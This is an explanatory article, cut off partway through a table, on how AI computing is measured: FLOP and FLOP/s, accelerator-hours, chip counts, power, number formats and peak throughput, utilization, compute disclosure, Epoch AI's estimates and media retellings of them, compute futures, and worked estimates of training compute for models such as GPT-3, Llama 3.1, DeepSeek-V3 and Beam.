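# Accelerator-hours, FLOP and gigawatts: how AI computing is counted and what the counts can mislead about

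## What do FLOP, accelerator-hours, chip counts and watts measure?

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to train and run AI models. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Almost all of that work is multiplying numbers and adding the results. Developers do it on accelerators, which are chips built for this arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), but Google designs its own, called the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium.

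People describe the size of all this in units that measure different things. A technical report might give GPU-hours, a company might announce how many chips it has bought, and a power utility thinks in megawatts. Lawmakers count operations: as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports, EU law draws a line at 1e25 of them (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California and New York draw theirs at 1e26. For the H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, the main units look like this:

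| Unit | Kind of quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | An amount of work | At most 3.56e18 from one H100 in an hour, in a 16-bit format |
| FLOP/s | A rate of work | 989 trillion at peak, in the same format |
| Accelerator-hour | Occupied time | Eight H100s for three hours make 24 H100-hours |
| Chip | A number of objects | 100,000 H100s |
| Watt | A rate of energy use | Up to 700 for one H100 |

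People count compute because it has been a good guide to results, at least under controlled conditions. When a developer trains a series of models of one design, the bigger runs do better, and the developer can predict fairly well from the smaller runs how much better they will do. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of models and their training compute. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) for the general link between compute and performance. According to the database's methods page, *Estimation*, compute still correlates with test scores across models that differ in design or data, but predicts them less well.

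### Operations, and operations per second

A floating point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures how much is done per second.

What counts as one operation is partly a matter of convention. Netlib's *Terms*, a teaching slide, counts an addition or multiplication as 1 operation, a division or square root as 4 and a logarithm as 8. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) say in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition. The choice of convention hardly matters for large language models, because matrix multiplications account for nearly all the operations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), by Nvidia researchers, includes only matrix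 multiplications in its operation counts.

How a multiply-add is counted matters much more. Matrix multiplication repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Modern chips do both in a single instruction, so some measuring tools count one operation. Chip makers count two, as does Epoch AI. Dividing a paper's count of multiply-adds by the speed on a chip's datasheet therefore gives half the true running time. Numerical analysts in the 1970s also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one "flop", and *Matrix Computations*, the textbook by Gene Golub and Charles Van Loan, switched to counting them separately only in its 1989 edition.

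"FLOPS" traditionally stands for floating point operations per second, a speed, while "FLOPs" with a small s is often the plural of FLOP, an amount. The two sound the same, and some writers don't distinguish them in print either. Nvidia's H100 product page lists speeds in "teraFLOPS" in one column and "teraFLOPs" in the next. In the technical post that introduced the chip, Nvidia (2022) promised "one exaFLOP" from a group of 256 GPUs, meaning a billion billion operations per second.

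The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends writing FLOP for an amount of computation and FLOP/s for a speed. Its comments include a real example of the confusion, a chat-group message comparing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the human brain. The message used "flops" for both the brain's speed and the total work of training GPT-3. If both figures were speeds, OpenAI would have needed a machine about 100,000 times faster than the fastest supercomputer. A commenter calculated from the message's figures that the training took as many operations as a brain performs in about 100 days. Lennart Heim, who had published estimates of training compute, added that readers often mistook his totals for a measure of performance. He doubted that the abbreviation was the only cause, since many people were unclear about what the number measured.

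Older papers sometimes use a third form, the petaflop/s-day. Like the kilowatt-hour, it multiplies a rate by a time to give an amount of work. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64e19 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 1e20.

### Hours, chips and watts

An accelerator-hour is one accelerator reserved or running for one hour. Four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days, or 480 GPU-hours. Epoch AI points out that the unit ignores the type of chip, so 20 GPU-days today represent far more arithmetic than they did ten years ago.

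The gap between reserved and running hours can be large. The AI company Reflection ran pretraining, the first stage of training, for its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 77% of that time went into steps that were kept in the final model. The cluster spent 1.7 days on other jobs. The run also recovered from failures 103 times, and the median recovery took nearly ten minutes, not counting the work lost since the last saved copy. Reflection could honestly report 3.2 million GPU-hours for the whole period or 2.5 million for the steps it kept.

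A chip count is the number of chips, which can differ in speed even when they share a name. Nvidia sells the H100 as a module for dense servers (SXM) and as a plug-in card (PCIe). According to the specifications in University of Tübingen's *H100* table, the card's peak is about a quarter lower, at 756 trillion FLOP/s against 989 trillion for the module. The differences between generations are much bigger, so analysts who want one total convert everything into H100-equivalents.

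Watts measure how fast equipment uses energy. A single H100 module draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. An H100 at full power for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours. The watt is already a rate, so giving energy in "watts per hour" is the same kind of mistake as confusing FLOP/s with FLOP. Electricity use is only a rough guide to the amount of arithmetic done. Bartoldson and colleagues note that it depends on the hardware, and that even on fixed hardware an operator can trade power against running time.

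### Number formats and peak throughput

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. BF16, a common training format, has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. FP8 has half as many, and Nvidia's H100 supports two versions of it: one with four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, and another with five and two, which has a wider range but less precision. Three bits for the digits allow only eight values between one power of two and the next. FP8 takes half the storage of BF16 and doubles the throughput. Some newer chips go down to 4 bits.

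A FLOP total reflects none of this. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number format in its database, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one.

Peak throughput is the highest speed that a chip's specification states for a given format. It comes from multiplying out the circuits, and no program has to reach it. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *peak FLOPS* has the sum for the H100 in BF16. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Each completes 512 multiply-adds per tick of the clock, each multiply-add counts as two operations, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

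528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion FLOP/s

In FP8 the peak is 1,979 trillion.

Nvidia's product page lists different figures, 1,979 trillion for BF16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8, both with an asterisk meaning "with sparsity". If two of every four values are zero in a pattern that the hardware recognizes, the chip can skip them, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as though the chip had performed them. Lockwood points out that the GPU does not do twice as much math. Ordinary training does not put zeros in the required places, so the right figure is the dense one, which is half the sparse one. Using the sparse figure by mistake is hard to spot afterwards because sparsity and FP8 each double the stated rate, so 1,979 trillion is both the sparse BF16 figure and the dense FP8 figure.

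For the newer GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from Nvidia's figure for a rack of 72 GPUs, which is 360,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats with sparsity. Dividing by 72, and then by two to remove the doubling from sparsity, gives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

### Utilization

Real training runs fall well short of the peak. Utilization is the fraction they reach, and most technical reports give it as model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

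MFU = useful FLOP ÷ (accelerators × seconds × peak FLOP/s)

The main obstacle is moving data. A chip does no multiplication while it waits for numbers to arrive from memory or from another chip across the network. Bartoldson and colleagues reworked ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, so that it needed significantly fewer FLOP, but it ran slower because the new version moved more data and had more separate steps to launch. A chip can also look busy without being productive. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) warns that when memory is the bottleneck, the "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen may stay high while MFU drops.

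To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. MFU doesn't count this repeated work as useful, but a companion measure, hardware FLOP utilization, includes it. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports 56.3% MFU and 57.0% hardware FLOP utilization for a trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s, the H100's predecessor. The two figures are close because the paper's method recomputes very little.

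Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30% to 50%, but recent runs can be well below that. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's pretraining settled at 21% of the BF16 peak and averaged 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart. A later stage on very long texts ran at 7.7%. The comparison with the 2022 tests is not quite fair to Reflection, because those were benchmarks on at most a few thousand chips, while Beam's was a production run on much faster chips, which are probably harder to keep supplied with data. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text, and only that part counts as useful work. Still, 40% looks like a generous assumption for a run like this.

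Utilization also depends on which peak is used as the denominator. A chip's peak varies with the number format, and researchers choose the format in different ways. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy* uses the peak for whichever format the run used. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always uses the BF16 peak. So does *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), even for 8-bit runs, to keep its results comparable with each other, and it cautions that the resulting values "are not utilization of the FP8 peak". An H100 that performs 396 trillion useful operations a second in FP8 has a utilization of 40% against the BF16 peak and 20% against the FP8 peak.

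### From chips to operations

We can use these quantities to calculate how much work a given number of chips does. For this example, we use the H100 in BF16 and assume 40% utilization.

1. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so at 989 trillion FLOP/s an H100-hour is at most 3.56e18 FLOP.
2. At 40% utilization it yields 1.42e18 useful FLOP.
3. A training run of 1e26 FLOP, the California and New York figure, therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours.
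4. Spread over 100,000 H100s, that is 702 hours, or 29 days.

At 700 watts per chip, the same 70 million hours would use up to 49 million kilowatt-hours in the accelerators alone.

Changing the peak, and nothing else, moves the answer a long way:

| Peak used | FLOP/s | H100-hours for 1e26 FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 trillion | 70 million | 29 days |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 trillion | 35 million | 15 days |
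| FP8, sparse | 3,958 trillion | 18 million | 7 days |

The last row is wrong for ordinary training, but it is the result someone would get by copying the largest FLOP/s figure from the product page. The middle row could be right for a run in FP8, but it optimistically assumes that the run still reaches 40% of the doubled peak. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic does not make data arrive any sooner, and real 8-bit runs mix formats. Nvidia's software for the H100 switches between FP8 and 16-bit calculation from layer to layer.

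Utilization matters just as much. If the developer reached only Beam's 18% utilization in BF16, the same 1e26 FLOP would take 156 million H100-hours, or 65 days on the 100,000 chips.

Outsiders usually have to estimate an unknown number of FLOP from a reported number of hours, so an error in the assumed peak carries over to the total. At 40% utilization, 70 million H100-hours come to 1e26 FLOP with the dense BF16 peak and 2e26 with the dense FP8 peak. Someone who meant to use the dense BF16 peak would also get 2e26 if they overlooked the asterisk marking the listed BF16 figure as the peak with sparsity.

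## Who reports these figures, and how did their use grow?

Researchers published the first of these figures, mainly for one another. In their 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported that training took five to six days on two consumer GPUs. Other researchers could then tell what hardware and how much time they would need to repeat the experiment.

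Researchers needed a unit other than GPU-days once they wanted to compare runs on different chips. OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" put several years of models on one chart by converting their training compute to petaflop/s-days. OpenAI used the same unit in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, whose largest version took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14e23 FLOP, to train. Kaplan and colleagues also used it that year, on the horizontal axis of their charts showing how results improve with compute.

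GPU-hours became common in reports on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA models, Meta listed about 1.02 million hours on A100 GPUs for the largest one, in a table of carbon emissions. GPU-hours suit that purpose because they convert easily into energy. Multiplying them by a rental price gives a cost. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours for its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour.

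Company executives prefer chip totals. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and almost 600,000 H100-equivalents counting its other GPUs. He didn't explain how he had converted the others, and the total didn't describe any particular model or experiment. It gave investors an idea of what their money was buying, and researchers an idea of the hardware they could use if they joined. Researchers seem to care about that, since Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the people he was trying to hire wanted the fewest staff reporting to them and the most GPUs.

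That same month he gave the size of Meta's planned data centers in gigawatts, announcing that Prometheus would reach 1 gigawatt in 2026 and that Hyperion could eventually grow to 5. Power is a sensible unit for such plans because a data center takes years to build and may house several generations of chips, and the utility that connects it needs to know its maximum draw rather than how much it will compute. Developers and cloud companies now announce many of their deals in gigawatts too, and OpenAI has given its total capacity in gigawatts for the end of each year since 2023. Legislators returned to the researchers' approach and wrote their thresholds in operations.

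Nobody seems to have counted how often the press uses each of these units. Examples show that the figures have spread well beyond research papers, but not how fast.

### Training compute becomes a secret

As companies announced more about their data centers, many published less about their models. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the hardware or training compute it used, citing competition and safety.

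The best measurements of this secrecy come from a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items, nine of them about compute. A company could earn points for disclosing:

- the compute for the final training run, and the total including experiments
- how long development took
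- the type and amount of hardware, and who provided it
- the electricity, carbon emissions and water
- how the company divides its compute among its teams

Training compute was one of the most opaque topics in the index. Naming the provider was the only compute item that a clear majority of companies met. It was probably the easiest, yet four of the 13 failed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34 items on the resources behind a model, which cover data as well as compute. Mistral and Midjourney met none.

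The average score across all 100 items rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. The fall probably exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers rewrote the test and scored a different set of companies. In the new test, 55 items were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several items stricter.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the scoring, though. In 2024, 14 companies prepared reports for the researchers, and several revealed their FLOP and hardware for the first time. In 2025 only seven companies took part. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed 6e23 FLOP of training compute in 2024, along with its electricity use and carbon emissions. A year later it disclosed none of these figures but still ranked among the three most transparent companies.

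Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* criticizes Meta for releasing no technical report on Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. But Meta did publish a shorter model card, which listed 7.38 million H100-hours for two Llama 4 models.

The capacity announcements don't make up for missing information about training runs. If a company discloses only its chips, outsiders learn roughly how much computing it could do, which sets only a loose upper limit on how much it used for any one model.

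### Epoch AI fills the gap

For closed models and company fleets, the public figures are therefore mostly estimates, and many of them come from Epoch AI. Besides its database of models, the group now runs four linked databases of hardware, three of which it launched in 2026:

| Database | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Sales | How much capacity have chip makers sold? | Earnings reports, analysts' estimates, news reports |
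| AI Chip Owners | Who owns it? | Nvidia's statements about where its revenue comes from |
| AI Chip Users | How much do the leading developers use? | Power disclosures, spending, Epoch AI's other estimates |
| Frontier AI Data Centers | How big are the largest sites? | Satellite images, permits, company announcements |

Much of the work consists of inferring figures from financial reports. For example, Nvidia often states what share of its data center revenue comes from "hyperscalers" or from "large cloud providers". Epoch AI takes the first term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta, and the second to mean the same companies without Meta.

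The databases also draw on one another, so a mistake in one can spread. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* explains how the group estimates the number of Trainium2 chips that Amazon has deployed. The group starts with its own data center research, which estimates that two data centers serving Anthropic together held 1.3 million of the chips in January 2026. It then assumes that Anthropic's sites hold "perhaps about 50%" of all Trainium2s, which implies a total of 2.6 million. The total would be 3.25 million if the true share were 40%, and 2.2 million if it were 60%. Epoch AI has other evidence to check this against, including an analyst firm's estimate for 2024, but that estimate combines Trainium with another Amazon chip.

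Epoch AI is fairly open about these weaknesses. On the page for its users database, Epoch AI (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so it often has to work backwards from power or spending. It gives a 90% range with each estimate and admits that the ranges involve "some guesswork". The ranges matter for anyone who wants to rank the companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these figures for December 2025:

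| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but Google DeepMind could easily have had more computing power. DeepMind's range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its enormous fleet among its AI lab, its cloud customers and everything else. The same problem affects Meta, which is a reason to be careful with company-wide totals like Zuckerberg's 600,000.

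Anyone may reuse Epoch AI's data for free as long as they give credit, which must help it spread, but people who reuse it sometimes leave out some of the caveats. In early 2026, the Japanese bank MUFG published a chart of countries' "Relative AI Computational Power" in its investor note *The AI Weekly* (2026), crediting Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The chart gave the United States 75% and China 15%, with no ranges.

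### How 15 million H100-equivalents became a headline

On January 8, 2026, Epoch AI released its chip sales database and announced that global AI computing capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The technology site The Decoder covered the announcement in a short item. Comparing the two texts shows what happened to Epoch AI's qualifications. The left column comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* and the right from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

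| Epoch AI's announcement | The Decoder's news item |
|---|---|
| More than 15 million H100e | The same |
| A cumulative total of chips sold or delivered | "Global computing capacity" |
| Converted by peak 8-bit operations per second | Converted by "performance" |
| Over 10 GW, before the overheads of servers and data centers | Over 10 GW |
| Nvidia's B300 chip makes up most of the *capacity* it sells | The B300 generates most of Nvidia's AI *revenue* |
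| Estimated from financial reports, company disclosures and other evidence | Estimated from financial reports and analysts' estimates |

The Decoder identified the figure as an estimate and named its source and the five chip makers it covered. It left out that the figure depended on a number format and that the real power draw would be higher than the one given.

Epoch AI is partly responsible for the loose wording about capacity, because it too used the phrase "global AI compute capacity". A cumulative count of sales is not quite the same as capacity, because it can include chips that still lack a building or a grid connection and chips that have already failed.

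The change from capacity to revenue may not be a slip. The Decoder also reported that the H100 had fallen below 10% of revenue, a figure that is not in the announcement, so it may have taken both claims from the database itself. The two statements still differ, because a newer chip usually offers more computing per dollar and so can account for most of the capacity sold before it accounts for most of the revenue.

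Other retellings went further. Aigazine's *Global AI Compute Capacity Hits 15 Million H100-Equivalent Chips* announced that the world had "just crossed a major milestone", but the recent event was Epoch AI's publication of a database.

A total like this also goes out of date quickly. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart based on the same measure, included the full 8-bit definition and showed the five chip makers' sales for the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, and the other three about 580,000 between them. Together they sold roughly 4.5 million in three months, or 30% of the 15 million, so the January figure was probably far too low by the summer.

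Confusing the databases can also make a total too high. Voronoi also published a total of 79 million H100-equivalents for 496 large clusters in ten countries, and credited it to Epoch AI. That is more than five times the January total for the whole world. Growth during 2026 could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Epoch AI also keeps a list of computing clusters that includes planned ones, and someone probably added those to the working ones. The text under the chart, however, said that the countries "operate" all the clusters.

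Readers can learn little about the companies that build the most advanced models from a world total, even a correct one. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers above add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with a world total of 15 million. By these estimates, most of the world's AI chips were with other companies or were used by Google and Meta for other work.

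### A price for the accelerator-hour

Accelerator-hours are also bought and sold. Many AI companies rent chips by the hour from cloud providers, mostly under private contracts, and have trouble finding out whether they got a good price. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* says that an hour on an H100 costs whatever the supplier asks. Data companies have begun to publish indices of rental prices, and in 2026 several exchanges set out to create futures based on them.

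A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. CME Group (2026), the Chicago exchange company that also trades oil and corn futures, announced two in August, one for the H100 and one for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. Both follow indices from Silicon Data, a start-up that tracks GPU prices. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and traders can buy or sell contracts up to 36 months ahead. When a contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index, and nobody delivers any computing.

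Suppose an AI company expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next year and buys 1,000 contracts. If the index ends up 50 cents an hour above the agreed price, the company receives 1,000 × 730 hours × $0.50 = $365,000, which helps pay its higher rent. This only works if the company's own rent moves with the index. It may not, because H100-hours are much less uniform than barrels of oil. Prices for the same chip vary with the region, how the chips are connected and the terms of service. Suppliers also can't store unused hours when prices are low and sell them later.

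CME planned to start on October 5, subject to approval by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates U.S. futures. Its chairman, Michael Selig, favored the idea in principle. The law firm Willkie's *Great Question, Let's Break It Down* (2026) reports that Selig said America could not win the AI race without a robust market in compute derivatives. But when the CFTC asked for public comments in August, it listed opaque pricing and market concentration among the obstacles, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026).

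Criticism of futures on AI computing power shows how hard it is to agree on a price for an accelerator-hour. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times* and The Information, quotes several critics. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, sees a practical use for the futures but warns that related companies could fake demand by trading with each other in a thin market. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, expects manipulation if an index relies on short-term rentals, because a few cheap deals can move the price.

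Bahou has a stake in this market. Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, reports that Compute Desk will spend part of its new funding on its own price indices. The supporters have interests too. DRW, a trading firm that backs Silicon Data, plans to have three teams trade in this market, and Silicon Data's index would determine who gets paid. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, found that the competing exchanges CME, Intercontinental Exchange and Architect were each working with a different price benchmark, so traders may end up with several reference prices for what is nominally the same hour.

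The CFTC extended its review in September, and on November 4 CME agreed to wait another 60 days, provided that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is now unlikely to begin before early 2027, according to 金融界.

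## How is training compute worked out from accelerator-hours?

Outsiders can turn a developer's accelerator-hours into FLOP with the same multiplication as in the earlier H100 example. This is the hardware method:

training compute = accelerators × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

They can also ignore the hardware and count the operations that the model's design calls for. For a language model, a short formula is usually enough:

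training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and the count includes repeats if the developer trains the model on the same text more than once. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. OpenAI introduced both methods in its 2018 post "AI and Compute".

Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. For some models it lacks the information for either method and uses benchmark scores instead.

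### Where the 6 comes from

Training on a piece of text has two parts. In the first, the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. This takes one multiply-add per parameter, which counts as two operations.

In the backward pass, the computer works back through the layers to find how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which it uses to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

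The appendix to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has an early version of this calculation. It counts two operations per parameter per token, then multiplies by three to account for the backward pass. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175e9 × 300e9 = 3.15e23 FLOP, compared with OpenAI's own total of 3.14e23.

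The formula is approximate, mainly because of two parts of the model. One is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. Part of that computation grows with the length of the text and does not depend on the number of parameters. The GPT-3 paper leaves it out because it was typically less than 10% of the total.

Embeddings cause the opposite error, making the short formula's estimate too high. They are tables in which the computer looks up a list of numbers for each token, so they contain parameters but need no multiplication. For the original 2017 Transformer, the formula gives 9.45e18 FLOP, about a third more than the 6.97e18 that Epoch AI calculated layer by layer, because about 30% of the model's parameters were in embedding tables. That share is much smaller in today's large models.

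### Mixture-of-experts models

Many layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The formula should therefore use only the active parameters, meaning those used on each token. The GPT-3 paper made a similar adjustment for T5, a Google model that used only half its parameters on each token.

The adjustment is large for recent models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are active. Using the total would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 21.

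Comparisons by size can also mislead because developers now train small models on enormous amounts of text. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to a list of open models, using active parameters where needed. It puts Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 1.7e24 FLOP, more than twice the figure for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama, because Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens and Meta about 15 trillion.

### Llama 3.1 405B

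Meta published enough about its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. The model isn't a mixture of experts, so all 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.79e25 FLOP

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours. If every chip had run at its dense BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the whole time, the total would have been:

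30.84e6 hours × 3,600 × 989e12 = 1.10e26 FLOP

The remaining input is utilization, which Meta reported as 38% to 43%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range for its own estimates. At these rates, the hardware method gives 4.2e25 to 4.7e25 FLOP, which is 10% to 25% more than the operation count. The likely reason is that Meta measured utilization while training was running normally, whereas the reported hours also include interruptions and perhaps some other work. Dividing the operation count by the maximum the accelerators could have performed in all the reported hours gives a utilization of 35%.

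This is good agreement, but it doesn't hold for the smaller Llama models. Wani and colleagues list 1.46 million H100-hours and 7.49e23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 8B, which implies a utilization of only 14%. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B is 26%. Small models may have run less efficiently on Meta's clusters, or Meta may have included more than the main training run in the hours. An outsider who knew only the hours for the 8B model and assumed 40% utilization would get 2.1e24 FLOP, nearly three times the listed count.

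The same uncertainty affects conversions from training compute to accelerator-hours. Wani and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-8B took 1.26 million H100-hours, assuming 38% utilization. At the 14% implied for the Llama model of the same size, it would have taken about 3.4 million.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

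6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.29e24 FLOP

The pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours. The 2.788 million hours behind DeepSeek's well-known cost figure include later stages. The H800 has slower connections to other chips than the H100, but the same peak speed in the relevant formats. At the BF16 peak, the chips could have done 9.48e24 FLOP in the pretraining hours, so the implied utilization is 35%, the same as for Llama 3.1 405B.

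But DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, and utilization measured against the FP8 peak is half as high, at 17%. Neither peak is quite right because the run mixed the two formats. For such runs, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates a combined peak, weighted by the number of operations in each format. If DeepSeek did nine tenths of its operations in FP8, the combined peak would be about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s and the utilization 19%.

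An outsider's compute estimate from the hours depends on which peak they use. Assuming 40% utilization, the BF16 peak gives 3.8e24 FLOP, about 15% above the operation count, and the FP8 peak gives 7.6e24, more than twice the operation count.

Attention accounts for a larger share of the training compute in DeepSeek-V3 than in GPT-3 because so few of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are active. DeepSeek later reported a utilization of about 39% of the BF16 peak, using a count that included attention.

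The reported hours also help catch mistakes in an operation count. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 5.96e25 FLOP, which can't be right because it is six times what the chips could have done at the BF16 peak and three times what they could have done at the FP8 peak. The check only catches large errors. A count that was double the correct figure would imply a utilization of 69% against the BF16 peak, which is implausible but not impossible, especially for a run in FP8.

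### A run from 2026

Beam, the open-weight model that Reflection released in November 2026, used almost as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.34e24 FLOP. Reflection used about 2.5 million GPU-hours on the training steps it kept, also close to DeepSeek's figure. Its GPUs had more than twice the peak speed of DeepSeek's, at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, but Reflection achieved a smaller fraction of that peak.

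| Run | Accelerator-hours | FLOP by operation count | Maximum FLOP at the BF16 peak | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.79e25 | 1.10e26 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.5e23 | 5.2e24 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 2.664 million | 3.29e24 | 9.48e24 | 35% |
| Beam pretraining, kept steps | 2.5 million | 3.34e24 | 2.0e25 | 17% |

Reflection's average utilization was 18%, which would give 3.6e24 FLOP, so the two methods agree to within 10%. Without that figure, an outsider could easily assume 40% utilization for all 3.2 million hours and get 1.04e25 FLOP, which is three times the operation count and just over the EU's threshold of 1e25.

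*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller run with a similar problem. Its developers measured the average speed in each phase and multiplied it by the hours. Pretraining took about 235,000 A100-hours and came to 5.5e22 FLOP, an average of 65 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 21% of the A100's BF16 peak of 312 trillion. At 40% of peak, the same hours would give 1.06e23 FLOP, which is above the 1e23 that EU guidelines use as a rough test for a general-purpose model.

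This is a small sample, but three of the six models here had utilization of 21% or less. Epoch AI's typical range of 30% to 50% looks too high as a default, at least for small models and recent mixture-of-experts models. There isn't much data for setting a better one. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for just 22 models in its analysis of what drives the growth of training compute.

### When a chip can't reach its stated peak

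A reported utilization can also mislead when it isn't measured against the datasheet peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, gives two utilization figures for the same H100 runs. The chips averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s, which is 56% of Nvidia's stated peak of 989 trillion and 70% of 794.5 trillion, the highest speed achievable in practice according to an engineering handbook. Multiplying the 70% by Nvidia's peak would overestimate the compute by about a quarter.

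One reason for the gap is that chips slow down under heavy load to limit their power and temperature. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, its clock averaged 1.35 billion ticks a second, compared with the 1.83 billion used to calculate the stated peak. The slower clock would have limited the chip to 74% of that peak even if it had never waited for data.

The gap between advertised and measured speed varies by chip. *LLMQ* (2025), a project for training models on cheaper GPUs, reports that Nvidia's L40S reached only about 270 of its advertised 362 trillion FLOP/s in a large matrix multiplication, while the RTX 5060 Ti, a consumer card, reached 108% of its supposed peak. A utilization above 100% therefore does not always mean that the operations were miscounted.

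### Epoch AI's confidence bands

For most models in Epoch AI's database, at least one of the inputs is missing. Epoch AI labels its records by how much it had to assume, and each label stands for a 90% range:

| Label | 90% range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figure or all the inputs, or only utilization is missing |
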